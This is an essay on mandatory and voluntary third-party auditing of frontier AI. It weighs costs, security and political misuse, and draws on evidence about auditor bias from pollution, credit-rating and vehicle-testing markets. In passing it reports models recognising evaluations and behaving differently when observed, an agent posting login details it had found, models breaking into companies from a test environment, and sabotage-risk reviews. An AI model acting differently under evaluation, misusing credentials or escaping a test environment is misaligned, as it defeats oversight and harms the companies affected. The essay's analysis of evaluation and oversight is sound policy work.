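Continual verification would cost more than an annual audit, and delays could cost a developer more than the fees. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that preparations for automated AI research should impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never materialise. They also want to avoid putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

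Supporters can reply that the duty would fall on a few very rich companies and that, at 0.05 per cent of capital spending, the fees would be small. A compulsory scheme would also spread the expense across both careful and careless developers. Delay is a harder objection to answer. A state could reduce it by letting auditors examine models during development and setting deadlines for their reports.

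### Security

A developer has less control over who sees its secrets when it must admit an auditor it did not choose. The regulator would also hold unredacted findings about weaknesses in several companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. A list of flaws in a model's safeguards could help even an attacker who has no copy of the model.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors could work in secure environments and analyse encrypted data. The regulator could require strong cybersecurity before granting a licence. It could also let a developer object to a particular auditor on specific security grounds, though the regulator would make the final decision. These measures would reduce the security risk but not remove it, so supporters have to argue that the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of letting developers decide what outsiders may see.

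### State competence

Governments may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in related fields. As a small example, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, notes that since completing the work, one contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

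The Carnegie report also describes a dilemma about timing, since rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules written too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California conceded part of this in September, when they wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked developers to agree immediately on a framework for slowing down that third parties could verify, though not as a replacement for legislation.

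A government needs less expertise to assign auditors than to test models, because private organisations would do the technical work. It could assign them by drawing names from a list. But it would need much more expertise to judge whether an auditor's methods were good enough or whether evidence of danger justified a shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute's success in getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards shows that a government can build a capable team. Most American states would struggle to build their own, which is an argument for a federal body or one shared by several states.

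### Political misuse

Officials could misuse the power to halt a model by threatening a developer whose chief executive had criticised them. They could also repeatedly assign that developer the most hostile auditor. Fist and colleagues warn against creating regulatory machinery that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. California's proposed orders would take effect immediately, so a developer could lose customers before a court found that an order was unjustified.

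The November report contains safeguards, including a high threshold of evidence, court review and a duty to use the least restrictive measure. Assigning auditors by lot would address the risk of hostile appointments. Supporters can also point out that officials interfere even without such a statute. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Hashim supported intervention but noted that the government had not defined standards for when a model was safe to release. A statute that set a standard and a right of appeal would have given OpenAI more protection than that informal arrangement did.

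## The case against relying on auditors

Supporters of voluntary, professional, licensed and state-assigned auditing disagree about who should control auditors, but they all expect capable, independent auditors to make AI safer. Some researchers doubt this because they think even an honest auditor with full access couldn't tell whether a frontier model is safe. Those who take this doubt furthest would restrict the models or the companies directly. Critics in industry and the Trump administration object instead to compulsory audits. They think a company should be responsible for its own products and decide how to check them.

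### Why a clean test may not predict safe use

AI companies and outside evaluators agree, according to NPR, that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. One reason is that rare failures are hard to catch. If an auditor gives a model 3,000 tasks and it never misbehaves, a standard statistical rule lets the auditor say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 tasks. Over a million customer tasks, the model could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times.

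Even that calculation holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones. Mallen said that results may reveal little outside the settings of the test. A model might be tested for an hour with a few tools, then run for weeks in an office with an employee's email and passwords. An auditor can make tests more realistic but can't foresee every use.

Some models also recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in conditions where they believe nobody is watching. In August, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but when the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer. An evaluator could easily look like such a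 user. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor is less likely to notice the problem.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this method can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor who relied on sampling would have learned of a breach like July's only once it had begun.

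Testing gets harder still when agents work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. In July, OpenAI's agents left one another messages, and one posted login details it had found. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed this. One hundred agents form 4,950 possible pairs, so an auditor could not test every combination.

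Results can remain uncertain even when auditors have good access. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Auditors assessing danger would have to measure something harder to define than speed.

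Mallen sees some value in tests. He told NPR there was strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, counts evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety. Sceptics reply that even the best available evidence may be too weak to justify a certificate.

### How a favourable report can mislead

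An honest auditor might write that it found no dangerous behaviour in four weeks of testing under stated conditions. The developer might then say in a press release that independent experts had found the model safe. Customers who believed this might give the model more permissions, and legislators might put off stricter rules. The audit would then have increased the danger, even though every sentence in it was true. This could happen even without the competition between lenient auditors that worries Scholl.

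To apply the FRONTIER Act's standard, an IVO would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If testing cannot determine that likelihood, the IVO has to rely on its own judgement, and a government licence would make it easier for readers to mistake that judgement for a measurement.

Testing also carries risks. The July breach began in a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic's models broke into three companies from a testing environment. More audits would mean that testers switch off a model's safeguards more often to see what it can do.

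Critics who accept these arguments consider stronger measures. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026), a contributor to Tech Policy Press, argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. She points to medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Mowshowitz goes further, writing "We could stop the labs" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reads METR's findings as a sign that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little human help.

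A limit on development would avoid the need to prove that each new model is safe, but inspectors would still have to check that companies were obeying it. A drug-style approval system would rely on tests even more heavily than an audit does, so it would have the same weaknesses unless the regulator refused approval whenever the evidence was poor.

Companies that use AI can also protect themselves against models that nobody can certify. In an October essay, Nadella advised them to treat models as possible insider threats by assuming that a model could be compromised, restricting what it can do and making sure a person can always stop it (NDTV Profit, *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'*, 2026). One of his seven principles is that the process of checking a system must be independent of the system itself, so he isn't offering this advice as a replacement for auditing.

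### The case against compulsory audits

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when he spoke, made the bluntest case for leaving responsibility with AI developers. At the Dreamforce conference on 15 September, he said that AI needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He expanded on his position a week later on a New York Times podcast, saying that if developers really have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*).

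Nvidia's CEO objects to general safety regulation for AI, but *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he supported third-party safety auditors in the same interview. He also accepts new rules for particular products, such as self-driving cars, and opposes exempting AI companies from antitrust or liability law, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*.

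This view relies heavily on liability, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test its products properly. The company also knows its products better than a legislature does. Huang said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI developers put 80 per cent into capability. He expects the developers' balance to reverse.

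But liability works poorly for the largest risks. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth, so the threat of paying for it would not fully deter the developer. Victims also need evidence before they can sue, and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. Nvidia has an interest here too, since it sells chips to developers for training models, and regulation that slowed developers down could reduce its sales.

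The Trump administration also favours voluntary checks, though its officials have disagreed about how far to go. In May, Sacks persuaded the president to scrap an order that would have put models through an extended government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy about it. Under the order Trump issued instead, companies may give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* notes that the order rules out any mandatory or licensing scheme and warns against "overly burdensome regulation". The White House Accord took the same approach in September.

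#### Whether mandates favour large firms

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House panel in January that the administration wanted to spare AI start-ups from following many different state rules, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Critics can extend this point to audits, though he was not talking about them. A $10 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $5 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one earning $100 million.

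Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act largely meet this objection by exempting smaller developers. The objection is stronger for auditors. A large consultancy can afford the staff to handle licence applications, annual reports and strict cybersecurity, but a nonprofit with a few dozen employees may not be able to. A mandate could therefore push work towards firms like Accenture, which have more commercial ties to developers.

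#### Who would control the auditors

In September, Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators and said he wanted mechanisms that would make the idea "more than just talk". He added that governance "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should involve many countries and fields, including academia (The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026)). He didn't oppose a legal requirement in that post, and his concern about concentrated control applies just as much to a voluntary system in which two companies choose four or five evaluators.

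Events in Washington also give some reason to worry about government control. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a federal AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If one office could influence everyone who licensed or assigned auditors, a company with friends there might get an easier examination. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would help. The administration has so far been less open than that with its voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August and then kept private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

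#### Audits that do the minimum

The Center for Democracy and Technology found that assessments done to satisfy a law tend to do only the minimum, which is the best practical argument against mandates. Its guidelines, as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, also call for audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies. An auditor learns about those incentives from staff who are willing to talk. If managers regard the audit as a legal chore, they may supply every document the law requires but volunteer nothing else.

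Chiodo's experience suggests that this might achieve little. He told Krywko that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none, because auditors mainly need access to people. A legal right to interview staff wouldn't guarantee candid answers. Still, a legal minimum would be an improvement at any developer that currently admits no auditors.

### Too few evaluators

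Compulsory auditing would need many more people than the field has. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has placed six people inside Anthropic. Doing the same at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 of its staff, leaving few for research or for checking one another's work.

The range of skills an audit requires makes recruitment harder. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. The Center's guidelines list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects an evaluation may need to cover. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

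A mandate would create paid work and so attract more people to auditing, as Freedman and Hadfield expect, but training them takes years. If the mandate takes effect before enough auditors are trained, companies will have to hire whoever is available. Legislators could start with the few largest developers and the checks that need the least specialised knowledge.

### Checking conduct and certifying safety

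Defenders of auditing reply that auditors can be useful without certifying a model as safe, because they can check whether a company did what it said it would. ITPro reported that Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify that a developer is "keeping its safety commitments".

Suppose a developer promises that when its monitoring tool flags an agent scanning a network without permission, staff will stop the run within an hour. An auditor could check that promise as follows:

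1. Take the full list of alerts directly from the tool, so that the company cannot leave any out.
2. Select every serious alert and a random sample of the others.
3. Compare the time of each alert with the time at which the run stopped.
4. Interview the staff on duty about any run that continued.

If 58 of 60 runs stopped in time, the auditor can report that the company broke its promise twice and explain why. That report doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do next year or on whether the model recognises tests. If OpenAI had made such a promise, its response to the June alert would have broken it.

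METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". To certify this, an auditor would have to show that the models had no harmful aims that testing had missed, or that the company would catch them if they acted on such aims. But a model might recognise the tests, and the company could rely on catching sabotage only if its safeguards worked everywhere the models run, including against methods nobody has tried. Anthropic also extended its claim to some future models, which no auditor could have tested.

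An auditor can still judge whether a company's evidence supports its claim. In May 2026, METR concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. This gave readers reason to treat the question as unsettled, though it did not prove the models were dangerous. In November, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

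A company can fully keep a promise that is too weak, so someone still has to judge whether the promises are good enough, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act. Whoever makes that judgement again faces the uncertainty about safety, though an IVO could reduce it by recommending specific precautions instead of declaring a model safe.

Some promises are also hard to check because they depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the November report and the policy. Because the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, the company would have room to disagree. An auditor can much more easily settle whether staff stopped a run within an hour, so legislators who want enforceable commitments should ask for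 specific actions and deadlines wherever they can.

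## Whether auditors favour the companies that choose and pay them

Even a simple check, such as whether staff stopped a run within an hour, is useful only if the auditor reports late stops as late. An auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to call them borderline. Studies of pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and vehicle testers find that this kind of incentive biases results, slightly in some cases and severely in others. In one large trial, a regulator removed most of the bias.

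### What an auditor gains from a soft report

For an auditor that cares only about money, softening a report pays when:

(fall in the chance of renewal after a bad report) × (value of renewal) > (chance of exposure) × (loss if exposed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is 90 per cent likely to renew an auditor's contract after a favourable report and 50 per cent likely after a bad one. Renewal is worth $10 million to the auditor. If the auditor softens a bad report into a favourable one, it has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost it $20 million. Softening the report therefore brings an expected gain of $4 million (0.4 × $10 million) and an expected loss of $1 million (0.05 × $20 million).

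The table shows what happens when a regulator changes only one thing. A back-check is a second, independent check of a sample of an auditor's findings.

| Change | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss from softening |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $1 million |
| A public body assigns auditors by lot | $0 | $1 million |
| Back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 25% | $4 million | $5 million |
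| An exposed auditor loses a licence worth $100 million | $4 million | $5 million |

Each remedy alone makes honesty the better choice, but a weaker version may not. With these figures, the auditor profits from softening unless the chance of exposure exceeds 20 per cent or the loss exceeds $80 million. Back-checks that raised the chance of exposure from 5 to 15 per cent would still leave the auditor $1 million better off by softening.

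The same calculation applies to an evaluator that takes no fee, except that it stands to lose access rather than a contract. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but without access it could not do this part of its research, and its donors might lose interest. An evaluator that valued another year of access at $10 million would face the same temptation as the paid auditor. An evaluator with access to several developers has less to lose from offending one of them, unless the others take a harsh report as a warning.

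### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court has required yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures water and air pollution, and files a report with the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator in 2009 and 2010.

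Under the existing system, the regulator certified audit teams, renewed their certificates every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

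The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system and randomly selected the other 233 for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
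3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

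| Finding | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new package |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system tended to report numbers that satisfied the law without attracting attention. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The package made reports much more accurate, though auditors still reported too many results just under the limit.

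Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new package. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

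The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits improved plants' behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

#### What deserves the credit

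Because the researchers chose the plants at random, they can attribute the improvement to the package as a whole. They can also rule out that the package only attracted better auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Auditors became more accurate at plants that did not receive the package after one of their clients among those plants was back-checked. The trial did not separately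 estimate the effects of random assignment or central payment, the two parts most relevant to proposals for state-assigned auditors.

Duflo and colleagues think the remedies depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the work if the fee doesn't cover it. Without back-checks, an auditor can accept a higher fee without doing the work, or secretly take money from the plant. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Each remedy works on its own in the example above because the example leaves out these possibilities.

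The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press would select and pay assessors centrally, as in Gujarat. They also mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, but don't specify how often anyone would repeat an assessor's tests. Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this omission is serious.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though the researchers call these estimates tentative. They also warn that the results could fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

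### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had done the same four years earlier, so researchers can compare the two agencies before and after S&P's switch.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a generous rating.

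The average rise was modest. In an earlier summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put it at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point. That saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

The study compares ratings of the same bond, so a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the result. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because S&P chose when to switch and may have changed in other ways at the same time. But to explain the result, any other change would have had to raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest. The study doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before.

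Long relationships appear to have a similar effect. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with a longer history at a rating agency received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds. One explanation is that companies learn how to present themselves to an agency. A developer could likewise learn what satisfies an evaluator that returns every year.

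A rating agency's owners can also bias its ratings, separately from the fees its clients pay. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when they came from companies in which these two investors held important stakes. Nonprofit evaluators could face a similar problem, because their donors may hold shares in AI companies. Donors might have as much influence as large shareholders, since they can stop giving more easily than a large shareholder can sell its stake.

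#### Official recognition and the crash of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl describes how these government-certified agencies gave many of the bundles the top rating, AAA. If an analyst objected, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused the work would lose market share immediately, whereas any penalty for the ratings would come about a decade later and be too small to threaten its survival.

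Some people inside the agencies apparently judged the risks better. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had at least some of the expertise it needed, but its published ratings did not reflect that expertise. An AI auditor could likewise employ excellent researchers and still publish a report that reflected its commercial interests.

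Charging investors instead might not have solved the problem, because regulations let them hold less capital against bonds with better ratings, which gave them a reason to want generous ratings too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors could then earn those yields without holding the extra capital. If a law benefited an AI company's insurers or customers whenever an auditor certified its model, they too might prefer a lenient auditor.

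*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the think tank Progressive Policy Institute, gives the most direct defence of charging issuers for credit ratings. It concludes that this model produces a stronger and less biased signal than having investors or governments pay. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

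This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating all of them too highly. For frontier AI, the level of the rating matters more than the ranking, because a regulator can know that one model is safer than another without knowing whether either is safe enough to release.

### Choice and payment in vehicle testing

Vehicle emissions testing resembles a market of licensed AI auditors because a state sets the standard and licenses private garages to apply it, and drivers choose the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*.

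New York fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but some evidently attracted them by being lenient. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points from an average of 93 per cent. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

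The test fee was only $11 in most of the state and about $27 around New York City. Garages had more to gain from repairs, since servicing and repairing a popular family car could cost over $2,200 a year. Accenture faces a similar temptation because of its work installing Claude.

Bennett and colleagues could not randomly place garages next to competitors, but they tested other explanations for the link between competition and leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. Competition had a greater effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Both findings suggest that garages were passing cars to keep customers.

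Chile provides stronger evidence because its government decides how many inspection firms operate in each area and sometimes admits another. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied the effect of these new firms using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, existing firms' pass rate on the emissions test rose by about 5 percentage points from 90 per cent, so they failed about half as many cars as before. Recorded air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20 per cent.

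Pass rates rose most when a firm that had been alone in its market gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the New York study found such a small effect, since most drivers there already had several garages to choose from. The finding is also a concern for the FRONTIER Act, which would probably create a market with only a few IVOs. If IVOs behaved like Chilean inspection firms, licensing a second one would cause much of the harm.

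Drivers in Chile pay for the test even where there is only one firm, but they cannot go to a competitor. This suggests that the client's power to choose does more harm than the fee, which supports Brundage's idea that companies could pay for audits but not select the auditor. The comparison is limited because a single driver provides a tiny share of a testing firm's income, while one frontier developer might provide most of an IVO's. A developer that could not replace its auditor might still try to influence it by delaying payment or offering other work.

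Barahona and colleagues recommend either having one firm per market or assigning drivers among several firms. Assignment seems better suited to frontier AI, because a single auditor would have no rival to catch its mistakes.

The threat of losing a licence did not prevent leniency in either place. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert checks, but revoked 66 facilities' licences and suspended another 109. Sixty-six is roughly 0.6 per cent of the number of facilities in the study. In the worked example, a 0.6 per cent chance of losing a $100 million licence would offset only $600,000 of the $4 million gain. A garage that cheated often presumably faced a higher chance, but the chance in the example would have to exceed 4 per cent to outweigh the gain.

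### Bias without intent

All these calculations assume that auditors know when they are softening a report. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They call this process moral seduction. For instance, an evaluator might spend a week looking for an innocent explanation of a worrying result, accept a reassuring result within an afternoon, and regard both decisions as sound professional judgement.

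Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements. This happened even when people had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. An experiment can isolate the effect of an affiliation, but it can't show how strongly that affiliation would affect a trained auditor over several years.

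If auditors' bias is often unconscious, penalties should work less well than some other remedies. A $100 million penalty cannot deter an auditor from bias it doesn't know it has. Random assignment avoids this problem by removing the hope of renewal that causes the bias. Back-checks can also help by showing auditors their own errors.

Disclosing a conflict of interest looks less useful. It leaves readers unsure how far to discount a report, and it could even make the auditor more biased, as Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue in an article that Management And Accounting Web summarises. Readers are still better off knowing about a conflict, but they shouldn't assume that disclosure removes the bias.

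The Gujarat trial tested whether new incentives could overcome auditors' ties to their clients, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new package. But many of the false readings were probably invented, and the auditors who invented them would have known it. An AI evaluator interpreting an ambiguous log could be biased without knowing it, so rewards and penalties may do less to correct its judgement.

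Defenders of the accounting profession doubted that auditing needed reform. According to Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, one critic, Nelson, argued that reformers should trust auditors and collect more data first. Bazerman and his colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Nelson had a point about the shortage of data, and the Gujarat results, published seven years later, supplied some, although from a different kind of auditing.

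### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors also have a commercial reason to be honest, because a report from a firm with a bad reputation is worth little. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this from the same market in Gujarat. Most auditors there performed badly, but some performed well and seemed to earn more, although the estimates of their pay are imprecise.

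But plants with these better auditors also received fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The researchers suggest that good auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from scrutiny. If so, plants were paying extra partly for that protection. A respected AI evaluator such as METR could be valuable to a developer for the same reason, whether or not the evaluator intended it, because regulators might look less closely at a company once METR had worked inside it.

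Reputation may be a stronger check on auditors where they are few and well known. In the paper on their trial, Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors stronger reasons to do good work even when clients hire them. They add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Frontier AI evaluation is concentrated and its reports attract close public attention, so its auditors probably have more reason to protect their reputations than pollution auditors in Gujarat did. But reputation deters misleading reports only if outsiders can discover them, which is difficult when the developer controls the evidence.

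### A handful of developers and disputed measurements

AI auditors would probably favour the developers that pay them, as Gujarat's auditors favoured factories, because a developer can reward leniency in much the same way. The size of the bias is harder to infer from Gujarat. An IVO would have far fewer other clients than Gujarat's auditors did, which makes leniency more tempting, but closer attention from researchers and journalists also makes it riskier.

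The small number of developers also makes the Gujarat remedies harder to copy. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, a 20 per cent back-check would cover only two reports. A regulator would do better to recheck a sample of the findings in every report. Random assignment would still stop a developer from rewarding an auditor with another audit contract, but with only three IVOs, the developer could offer consulting work to all of them. The state would also need to ban such work.

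A bigger difference is that measurements of a frontier model are harder to check by repeating them. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same pipe, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. A second team testing a frontier model might get a different answer because the model behaves unpredictably, recognises the new test or has changed since the first visit. The regulator could not infer from the different answer that the first auditor had been lenient, so back-checks would raise the chance of exposing a lenient auditor by much less than they did in Gujarat.

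Stricter limits don't solve this problem if the tester controls the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of results also dropped sharply at the legal threshold, as it did in Gujarat. Researchers can spot that pattern across millions of tests, but they probably couldn't with only a few AI developers and a few reports a year.

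An estimate as wide as METR's for the pace of Anthropic's progress also leaves room for discretion. If an evaluator chose a figure near the bottom of the range, a second evaluator could not easily prove it wrong. Back-checks are better suited to questions about conduct. If the developer must keep its alert logs, for example, another auditor can recount late runs months later.

Honest reports also have to carry consequences, as they did for Gujarat's dirtiest plants. A developer covered only by the White House Accord faces no penalty for ignoring its auditor, so an honest report might change nothing unless the developer's directors, its customers or the public acted on it.

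## What AI companies have let outside evaluators see and publish

Even an auditor that doesn't want to please a developer can report only what the developer shows it and lets it publish. Supporters of voluntary agreements expect companies to open up as trust grows. OpenAI's dealings with evaluators between July and November 2026 tested that expectation, because the company invited them in after a serious failure and then negotiated terms for longer visits. It showed them far more than most earlier testers had seen. But it also decided what they could investigate, and in November it offered much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

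### Six days at OpenAI

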